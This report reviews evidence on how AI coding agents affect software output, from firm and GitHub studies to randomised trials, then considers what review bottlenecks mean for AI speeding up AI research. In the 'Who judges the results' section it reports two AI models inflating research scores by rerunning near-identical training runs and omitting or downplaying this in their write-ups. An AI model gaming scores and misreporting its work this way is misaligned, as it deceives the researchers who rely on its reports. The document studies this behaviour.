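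The researchers needed a starting level above zero to calculate a percentage change, so the result for releases includes only developers who had published one in the 11 weeks before adoption. It covers about 14,000 agent users, compared with roughly 119,000 for the result for lines. The 20% therefore leaves out any release by someone who, with an agent's help, published a program for the first time in years.

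Gains also varied a lot between tools. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among users of Codex or Copilot's interactive agent. The average gain was 20%, so users of GitHub's autonomous agent, the largest group, must have gained roughly 28%. The researchers can't tell whether some tools are better or just attract different developers.

Slow review probably does not fully explain why releases lag behind commits in this study. The researchers collected code only from projects' main branches, so most of the extra commits had already passed any review their projects had.

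Another possible reason is that developers put more into each release. If commits double and releases rise by 20%, each release contains about 70% more commits. A developer who publishes an update on the first of every month will publish 12 a year no matter how much code the agent writes. So the software could have improved by much more than 20%.

### How much of the gain is due to AI?

Demirer and colleagues also tested their method on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any machine. Adopters of both products had a burst of activity that soon faded. GitHub Pro had no clear lasting effect, while commits among Docker users settled about 23% higher. Docker may make people more productive, but even if all of the 23% came from people adopting tools at busy times, most of the 109% increase for interactive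 agents would remain.

The percentage gains were much larger for developers who had been less active before. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter, who had averaged less than one a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged 21. A full-time engineer at a software firm is probably more like the second group.

The researchers also have some evidence on whether gains grow with practice or with better tools, which matters for interpreting the rise between Chen and Stratton's August and November versions. They followed developers who started using Claude Code in its first three weeks. The gain fell at first and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Copilot's earliest users had the same model throughout 2022, and their gains did not grow with practice. This suggests that better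 models mattered more, although practice may help with agents in a way that it doesn't with autocomplete.

All of these results come from public code. According to Microsoft's data, only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent in November 2025 appeared in the public records. Those people did 73% of their work with the agent in public, so the study covers them well, but it is much less informative about engineers whose code is private.

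### Estimating how steps depend on each other

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of 0.25 entirely from autocomplete. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code, so any gain in releases must have passed through every step in between. The researchers looked for the elasticity and the weight of the previous step's output that together best reproduced the shrinking gains. The weight came out at 0.75.

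With those two numbers, a 228% increase in lines leads to the following gains.

| | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The model fits well, though the researchers chose two numbers to match only five results. They also assumed that every step works the same way, and they call the model highly stylised.

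In this formula, even unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also help with later steps, for example by summarising a change for the person checking it. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of those steps.

### More apps, but not more use

If developers publish more software, app stores should have more new apps. Demirer and colleagues checked four marketplaces with data up to May 2026.

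| | Before agents | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month | about 100,000 |
| Google Play | about 42,000, after years of decline | about 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 new extensions in 2023 | about 13,000 |
| SourceForge | steady | no acceleration |

The growth in Apple's store best fits the timing of the spread of coding agents. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents were common, and Google removes so many apps that its figures are hard to interpret.

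Use of new apps did not rise. For the apps released each month, the researchers added up ratings (Apple) or downloads (Google and Chrome) over the first three months. The totals were flat for Apple and Google, and for Chrome they kept falling as they had before.

New apps also became less likely to attract even a small audience. During 2025, the share of new apps in Apple's App Store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra apps weren't giving people better choices.

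That conclusion seems a little too strong. If Apple's store gets 40,000 new apps in a month and 21% of them reach ten ratings, that makes 8,400 apps. By April 2026 the store was getting about 100,000 new apps a month, and if only 14% of those reach ten ratings, that makes about 14,000. Unless the share fell much further, more new apps were reaching a small audience than before, even though total use didn't grow.

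The lack of growth could mean that the extra apps are worse, or that people have no more time for apps than before. Good apps may also take longer than three months to catch on. The data can't separate these explanations.

App store counts also leave out a lot of useful software. The dental-software firm's text reminders wouldn't count as a new app because they would be an update to an existing product. A program that a company builds for its own staff wouldn't count either.

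### Speed and quality in open-source projects

Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University examined whole projects rather than individual developers. Neither measured the effect on releases, but both checked code quality, which Demirer and colleagues could judge only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

He and colleagues compared projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't. Most of the projects were small, and half had no more than three contributors. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used almost the same method to study autonomous agents in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent and required at least ten such pull requests, so that a single experiment wouldn't count. They also separated projects with no sign of earlier AI use from those that already had an AI code editor such as Cursor.

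Both teams measured quality with SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it. It produces warnings about likely problems and a complexity score for how hard the code is to follow.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Commits | 3% (not significant) | 36% | 3% (not significant) |
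| Lines added | 29% | 77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | 30% | 18% | 19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | 42% | 35% | 43% |

The 29% increase in code with Cursor is an average over all the months studied. The increase reached 281% in the first month but was short-lived, and later months showed no gain. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted.

Complex code slows later work, but probably not enough to explain why the gain disappeared. He and colleagues estimated that complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings increase roughly fivefold, to cancel out Cursor's effect on speed. More likely, many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped. Projects did produce more code in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions, although developers may also be more likely to edit those instructions when they are busy.

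Much of the added complexity comes from having more code. After accounting for project size, He and colleagues found that code in projects that used Cursor was about 9% more complex than it would otherwise have been. This modest increase supports the idea that reviewers at Chen and Stratton's firms asked for more changes partly because agents' code was harder to follow.

The gains from autonomous agents lasted longer than those from Cursor, but only in projects that were new to AI. After six months, these projects were still adding far more lines than similar projects without agents. Projects that already had an AI editor gained little or nothing. They were also larger and more popular, so they may have been slower to accept agents' changes for reasons unrelated to their earlier use of AI.

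The result for those projects is imprecise, because Agarwal and colleagues had only 117 of them and 73 comparison projects. The 95% confidence interval for lines runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%, so it doesn't rule out the 30% that Chen and Stratton found in August. The interval for projects new to AI starts at a rise of 44%, so the difference between the two groups is probably real.

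The quality results are less certain for agents than for Cursor. Agarwal and colleagues found signs that the projects that adopted agents already differed from the comparison projects in warnings and complexity before adoption. In projects with an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher two months before they first adopted an agent, so agents can't have caused all of the difference.

### Why heavy users of AI merge more pull requests

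Jellyfish announced in March 2026 that, in its benchmark of more than 700 companies, those in the top quarter for AI adoption merged twice as many pull requests as low adopters. According to Briefly's *'A rocket ship.' AI is doubling software output*, heavy adopters merged 2.2 pull requests per engineer per week, compared with 1.12 at low adopters. At the heavy adopters, at least three quarters of engineers used AI coding tools three or more days a week.

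Heavy adopters may have merged more pull requests than low adopters even before they had AI, so a low adopter would not necessarily double its output by using more AI. If the heavy adopters had merged 2.0 per engineer per week before AI and the low adopters 1.0, the heavy adopters would have improved by 10% and the low adopters by 12%. Heavy adopters would still be merging almost twice as many, but little of the difference would be due to AI.

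Heavy adopters were probably different from the start. Engineers who code all day have more use for an AI tool than those who spend half the day in meetings, and they would submit more pull requests even without it.

Platform Engineering (2026), summarising a talk by Jellyfish's Nicholas Arcolano, reports that firms that keep their code in one place had fourfold gains, while firms with highly scattered code had little or no gain. If centralised code also speeds up work done without AI, some of the difference between heavy and low adopters comes from how their code is organised rather than from AI.

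Chen and Stratton also used Jellyfish's records, but compared each firm with its own past. In the November version, pull requests rose by 35.7% after firms adopted agents, far less than the 100% difference between heavy and low adopters. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a firm can adopt agents without using them heavily. Still, existing differences between firms probably explain a good part of the 100% difference.

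The gap also narrowed in later editions of the benchmark, to 1.8 times in one and 1.7 times in another. The latter covered more than 1,000 companies and described the relationship as a correlation. Meanwhile, the share of top adopters' pull requests that came from autonomous agents rose from 14% to 48%. One might expect the gap to have widened if agents were the main reason for it, though low adopters were probably also using more AI by then, and the set of companies had changed.

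Jellyfish's own researchers now emphasise how uneven the results are. In *The State of AI*, Pardinas (2026) reports that only a few teams turn their AI spending into more merged work. At a typical company, the median user's monthly AI cost rose from $5 to $81 over ten months.

### Why the Harvard gains in code are smaller

The table compares the five sets of results. For the two studies with several kinds of tool or project, it gives the results for interactive agents and for projects new to AI.

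| Study | Data | Unit | Treatment | Code measure | End measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, November version | Private records of 655 firms | Firm | Firm adopts agents | Lines up 44%, pull requests up 35.7% | Resolved issues up 13.7% (borderline) |
| Demirer and colleagues | Public GitHub code, Microsoft usage data | Developer | Developer first uses an interactive agent | Lines up 741%, pull requests up 65% | Releases up 20% |
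| He and colleagues | Public GitHub code | Project | Project adds Cursor instructions | Lines up 29% | None |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Public GitHub code | Project | First pull request by an agent | Lines up 77% | None |
| Jellyfish | Private records of more than 700 firms | Firm | None (compares heavy and low adopters) | Twice as many merged pull requests | None |

A firm's average includes engineers who don't use agents. Among the most active developers on GitHub, interactive agents raised commits by 62%. If a third of the people at a firm gained that much and the rest gained nothing, the firm's commits would rise by about 21%, close to the 20% reported in Chen and Stratton's August version.

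The two teams also calculate averages differently. Demirer and colleagues average the developers' percentage changes. In their example, one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110. The average of the two percentage changes is 55%, but the developers' combined commits rise only 11%, from 101 to 112. Chen and Stratton's August figure for lines is closer to the combined calculation, because it divides the average number of extra lines by the average number before. Since the least active developers gain most from agents, averaging the percentages gives a much bigger number.

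The firms in Chen and Stratton's study write commercial code, which colleagues usually have to approve, while someone with a personal project on GitHub can merge whatever the agent writes. Many of the firms also had AI assistants before they had agents. If firms are like the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, agents would add less at those firms than in places new to AI.

The two studies mostly agree about the end of the process. The confidence interval for releases, about 15% to 25%, lies inside the range for resolved issues, roughly zero to 27%. But releases and issues are different, so similar percentages don't necessarily mean similar amounts of new software.

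Pass-through is also similar when code is measured in pull requests. It is about 0.31 for interactive agents on GitHub (20 ÷ 65) and 0.38 at Chen and Stratton's firms. When code is measured in lines, it is 0.03 on GitHub and 0.31 at the firms. The studies therefore differ mostly in their estimates of how many lines agents add.

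## Randomised trials of AI coding tools

In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use a tool. This removes a problem with all the studies so far, in which people and firms chose when to adopt AI. For example, Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* describes research by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill that compared 16,223 developers with themselves over 43 weeks. In the weeks when they used Copilot most, developers completed about 40% more pull requests per hour of coding than in weeks without it. But they may have used Copilot most in weeks when their work happened to suit it. The researchers checked for this and still found the pattern, but they could check only for differences they could measure. Random assignment would spread those weeks about equally between developers with and without the tool.

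Most trials measure how long a task takes or count pull requests over a few months. They seldom follow the work until the firm finishes it, and a trial inside one firm can miss a bottleneck.

Suppose a firm has ten engineers who each submit ten pull requests a month, and its reviewers can handle 100. A researcher gives a tool to five engineers at random, and those five submit 13 each. The firm now has 115 pull requests, but its reviewers still approve only 100. If they approve the same share of everyone's requests, each engineer with the tool gets about 11.3 approved, and each engineer without it gets 8.7. The researcher correctly finds that engineers with the tool get 30% more work approved, although the firm approves no more than before. Chen and Stratton compared whole firms, so a queue like this would affect their results, though they didn't assign anything at random.

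### The early trials of Copilot

The first two trials tested Copilot when it only autocompleted code, and are now mainly of historical interest. In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They timed each programmer until the code passed twelve automatic tests. The pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking two and a half hours or more.

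Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 89%, because only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey. It is fairly clear that Copilot made people faster, but how much faster is uncertain.

This task strongly favoured AI, because the programmers had no old code to understand and no colleagues to satisfy, and they could see the tests in advance. Peng and colleagues didn't study code quality, and they acknowledge that results may differ on large projects where developers work together. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

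In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed trials that three companies had run while deciding whether to adopt Copilot. The conditions were much closer to ordinary work.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics manufacturer (unnamed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Start | September 2022 | July 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
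| What chance decided | Who got Copilot | Who got Copilot | When each team got Copilot |
| Time before everyone had access | 8 months | 4 months | About 6 weeks |

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access to the AI coding tool signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders the following February raised the figure to 42.5%. Soon afterwards, the developers without access began asking for it, and the trial ended.

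The researchers compared everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, then adjusted for how many used it. They didn't compare users with non-users because people who chose to use the tool may have differed from those who didn't.

Across the three companies, Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 26% among those who used it, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% interval, about 6% to 46%, is very wide for a trial of almost 5,000 people. Pull requests are a noisy measure. The average Microsoft developer completed fewer than one a week and none in most weeks, but one developer completed 892 in a week. Commits rose by 14%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

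At Microsoft, recent hires and junior staff gained significantly from Copilot, while longer-serving and more senior developers did not. If senior developers do most of the reviewing, Copilot helped reviewers less than it helped the people submitting code.

These results are compatible with the much smaller gain from assistants in the Harvard study. If 40% of a firm's engineers use Copilot and each submits 26% more pull requests, the firm's total rises by about 10%, or by 2% at the lower end of the interval. Chen and Stratton's August estimate for assistants was 5%, which is between these two figures.

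### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on their own open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers knew this code very well, having worked on it for five years on average.

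The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. Because the tasks were already fixed, nobody could appear more productive by splitting one task into three. The developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and reported all the time they spent on each task, including corrections after review.

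The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

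With AI, the developers also wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same expected length. Since the tasks took 19% longer, that is roughly 24% more lines per hour (1.47 ÷ 1.19). A researcher who counted lines would have concluded that AI made these developers faster. The extra code doesn't seem to have caused much trouble in review, because the developers spent about as long on corrections afterwards with AI as without it.

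This result is consistent with the 2022 trial. A freelancer writing a small server from scratch has much more to gain from AI than someone who has made 1,500 commits to the same project and knows things about it that nobody has written down. Becker and colleagues warned against applying their result to other settings or later models. The result is poor evidence about the agents that firms use now.

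The gap between belief and measurement has held up better, because it gives a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of their own speed. But people don't always err in the same direction. In the 2022 trial, the programmers underestimated Copilot's benefit, guessing that it made them 35% more productive.

### Why the next trial became unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they didn't trust the results, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

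Some developers refused to take part. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Leaving out a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly can hide most of its benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Together they take 40 hours without AI and 21 with it, a saving of almost half. If she submits only the ten small tasks, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

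METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers lost less money by saying no. Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had submitted if they had to do them without AI. If they gave up on the hardest of these, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made time harder to measure. If a developer starts an agent on one task, works on a second while she waits, and finishes both after two hours, she could report either two hours or one hour for each. The first answer makes tasks done with AI appear to take twice as long as the second does.

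The raw estimates were an 18% reduction in time for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and a 4% reduction for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Neither is statistically significant. METR still thought it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, because participants said so and because the missing people and tasks were probably the ones with the most to gain. That reasoning is sound, but it gives little indication of how large the speedup was.

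*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, reached a similar conclusion. It estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers withheld some tasks of this kind from the experiment, so the estimate for the whole sample is probably too low.

Still, better recruitment wouldn't solve a problem with the 20-hour task in the example. If the developer would never have done it by hand, then she spent two hours getting something she wanted only a little, and AI didn't save her 18 hours.

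METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### Trials in 2026

A trial can avoid the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot that METR published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. They were randomly assigned to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because nobody worked without AI, the pilot measures only the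 improvement from one model to the next. It also tested a single task with an easily measured result.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), a trial of social scientists, comes closer to measuring finished work. Researchers recruited people who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. Six months later, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

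This resembles the Harvard study's finding of more code but little more finished software, and because the trial was randomised, differences between people who adopt agents and those who don't can't explain it. But six months is short for a research paper, so some of the extra projects may still produce one. The control group was also free to use AI, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those who got Claude Code. With such a small difference in use, the trial could easily miss a modest effect on papers. Social scientists also don't have a firm's system of code review, so something else may be delaying their papers.

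Researchers also can't simply average the trials' results, because the trials use different measures, such as minutes per task, pull requests per week and papers per half-year. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures related to productivity, of which a typical study uses about five.

### How a fast task becomes a small gain for the firm

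A large speedup on a task and a small gain for a firm can both be true, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes up a share *s* of the time, and a tool reduces coding time to a fraction *t* of what it was, the total time becomes

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *t*

For the text-message feature, *s* is 0.3 (three days of coding out of ten), so halving the coding time cuts the total by 15%. People who spend all the saved time on more features can finish about 18% more (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18).

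| Reduction in coding time | Reduction in total time | Extra features in the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 18% |
| 56% (the 2022 trial) | 17% | 20% |
| 90% | 27% | 37% |
| 100% | 30% | 43% |

The last row shows the limit on output if only coding gets faster. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives the general formula for this limit as 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) when the other tasks are a strict bottleneck. If coding is half of the work (*s* = 0.5), output can at most double.

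Two further adjustments bring the gain close to what Chen and Stratton found. Suppose review is 15% of the work and takes 26% longer per feature, as the November labour figures imply. The extra review adds back about four percentage points, so time per feature falls by 11% instead of 15%, and an engineer finishes 12.5% more features. If only 60% of the firm's engineers use the tool, and the others do none of the extra reviewing, the firm finishes 7.5% more. A trial would show that AI halves coding time, even though the gain across the whole firm might be too small to distinguish from zero.

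A trial could measure the firm's gain directly by randomly assigning whole teams, each with its own reviewers, to work with or without agents, and counting the work they finish over about a year. Assigning by team is practical, since Microsoft did it with 1,130 of its developers. Finding teams willing to give up agents for a year would be much harder. A company could instead let every team keep its agents and give randomly chosen teams an extra reviewer who knows the code. If those teams finished noticeably more work than the others, that would be strong evidence that review had been limiting how much they finished.

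## What a review limit means for AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies want their agents to speed up research on AI itself. Better AI would then speed up the research further, in a loop often called recursive self-improvement. If review holds back ordinary software firms, something similar might hold back this loop. The argument goes like this:

1. AI research depends on more than writing code.
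2. People still judge the results.
3. Judging has not sped up as much as coding.
4. So faster coding alone speeds up research much less than it speeds up coding.

Chen and Stratton studied companies that write commercial software, not AI laboratories, so their results support this argument only by analogy. A laboratory has plenty of ordinary code, which colleagues review much as they would at the dental-software firm, but it also runs experiments. A reviewer of the text-message feature checks whether the code does what the issue describes, while someone judging an experiment has to decide whether the result is true, new, and worth building on.

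### Research takes more than code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. The research group Epoch AI has made a first attempt at a more detailed list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories.

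Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how far engineering skill gets an agent. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing. One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits separately by changing its weights, the numbers inside the model. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that analyses tables becomes less accurate on new data. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

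The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' early ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

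This is good evidence that research needs more than engineering, although it comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But a rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

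### Who judges the results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that shows why somebody has to check an agent's results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that train AI, to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that people had published too recently for either model to have seen.

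Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points, even if the method does nothing. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The researchers had to check everything themselves, which used up some of the time an automated researcher ought to save.

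Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because carefully reviewing each one took days of work by someone who knew the question well. If an agent produces a paper every six days and a review takes two days, one expert reviewing full time can keep up with three agents.

AI might take over some of this judging. In the same experiment, an AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over about fifteen rounds of revision and never accepted one. It found many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

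Anthropic has some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. Its researchers found 129 moments at which a colleague had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged the AI's suggestion better than the human's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. At another 127 moments, where the colleague had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. So AI can't yet replace a researcher who is making good choices, though it could be quite useful to one who has gone off course.

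These results may date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When Epoch AI tried newer models on its invention test, GPT-6 Astra scored best but still fell short of the human method, which it had probably learned about in training. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee. So for now, people still have to judge much of what AI produces.

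### What the laboratories report

Most of the laboratories' figures measure activity, so it is harder to say whether judging has kept up with coding. The survey figures from late 2025 come from O'Reilly, the other Anthropic figures come from *When AI builds itself*, and the OpenAI figure comes from the technology site The Decoder.

| Company and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | 50% more productive | Self-reports in a survey of 132 engineers |
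| Anthropic, late 2025 | 67% more | Pull requests per engineer per day |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | About 4 times as much | Output with AI compared with none, median self-estimate of 130 research staff |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much | Merged code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, mid-2026 | More than doubled | Tokens per researcher after GPT-5.6 arrived |

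The OpenAI figure counts tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, so it shows that researchers use AI more but doesn't measure their discoveries. Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and thinks the fourfold estimate is somewhat high too. In the 2025 survey, engineers said that 27% of their AI-assisted work wouldn't have happened without AI. Some of that work was useful, but O'Reilly points out that some of it was work nobody had thought important enough to do, and all of it takes up reviewers' time.

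Anthropic also reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck". That fits what Chen and Stratton found, but the eightfold figure counts merged code, so review can't have held back most of the extra code. If an engineer spent 10% of her time on review in 2024, reading eight times as much code at the same speed would take 80%. People at Anthropic must therefore be reading faster, reading less of each change, or leaving more of the reading to AI.

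An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic tested it on old code and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement. But the test doesn't show how often the AI would miss bugs that people normally catch, and a company would need to know that before it let AI review code alone.

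So the claim that judging lags behind coding is only partly right for AI laboratories. At Anthropic, checking code seems to have sped up a great deal, though perhaps at some cost in thoroughness. There is much less evidence that judging research has sped up.

### Work that a machine can check

The argument is weakest where a computer can check the result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Nobody has to review each attempt, because a timer measures the speed and fixed tests check that the code still works.

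Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Yet none of the models produced a fundamentally new method. They mostly combined techniques similar to ones already published. This helps explain why Fable 5 did so well here and so badly at inventing a training method.

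Agents have also done well on a scored problem in AI safety. Anthropic's researchers asked whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, and scored each method by how much of the strong model's potential it recovered. Two people recovered about 23% in a week. A group of agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and someone still had to discover that the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

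Mathematical proof is a stronger kind of check. If an agent writes code along with a formal proof that the code is secure in a particular way, a small, trusted program can check each step of the proof. It then hardly matters how much code the agent writes or whether anyone has time to read it.

But a proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. A proof that the dental firm's reminder program never crashes wouldn't show that it texts the right patient. Scores have a similar weakness. In the test Owen and Bye describe, the models inflated the score by repeating runs.

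How much AI research a machine can check is unknown. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a well-defined score. Epoch AI found that progress in AI capabilities had clearly accelerated on several measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

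### Would bottlenecks slow an acceleration?

People on both sides of this debate cite Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the slower steps limit how much the whole process can speed up. Much of their disagreement is about how large a share of research those steps make up. The table shows how much faster research would go if AI did some of the work 100 times as fast and the rest took as long as before.

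| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the gain would be small if many stubborn bottlenecks remain. The possible bottlenecks it lists include computing power, data from real-world experiments, and obstacles nobody has noticed because something else is currently in the way. For example, few people saw how important energy for data centres would be until companies had started spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. It makes an exception for work such as making existing AI systems more efficient, where results are easy to check and progress has been fast.

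Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up less than 10% of research work. If people kept only 5% of the work, research could go 17 times as fast. Anthropic also argues that great insights are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. But its estimate covers choosing what to do, not checking the results. If checking took another 15% of the work and AI couldn't speed it up, research would go less than 5 times as fast.

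Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the remaining human tasks to go fairly soon. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he sees a chance of more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. His newsletter, in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), cites the length of task that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. OpenAI has already taken a step in this direction. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. (Post-training is the later stage that makes a raw model useful.)

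Economists are divided too. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a simple model in which automating 13% of tasks would be enough for explosive growth. That model leaves out the kind of bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti studied, which would make growth trail off. The column treats these bottlenecks as important, but shows that AI could overcome their drag on growth by taking over new tasks fast enough. A review limit would therefore matter much less for AI research if AI soon learned to review.

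Two researchers at METR helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which examines possible limits on data, computing and experiments. According to METR (2026), they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much the discovery of better algorithms would speed up as models improve. This uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about confident forecasts in either direction.

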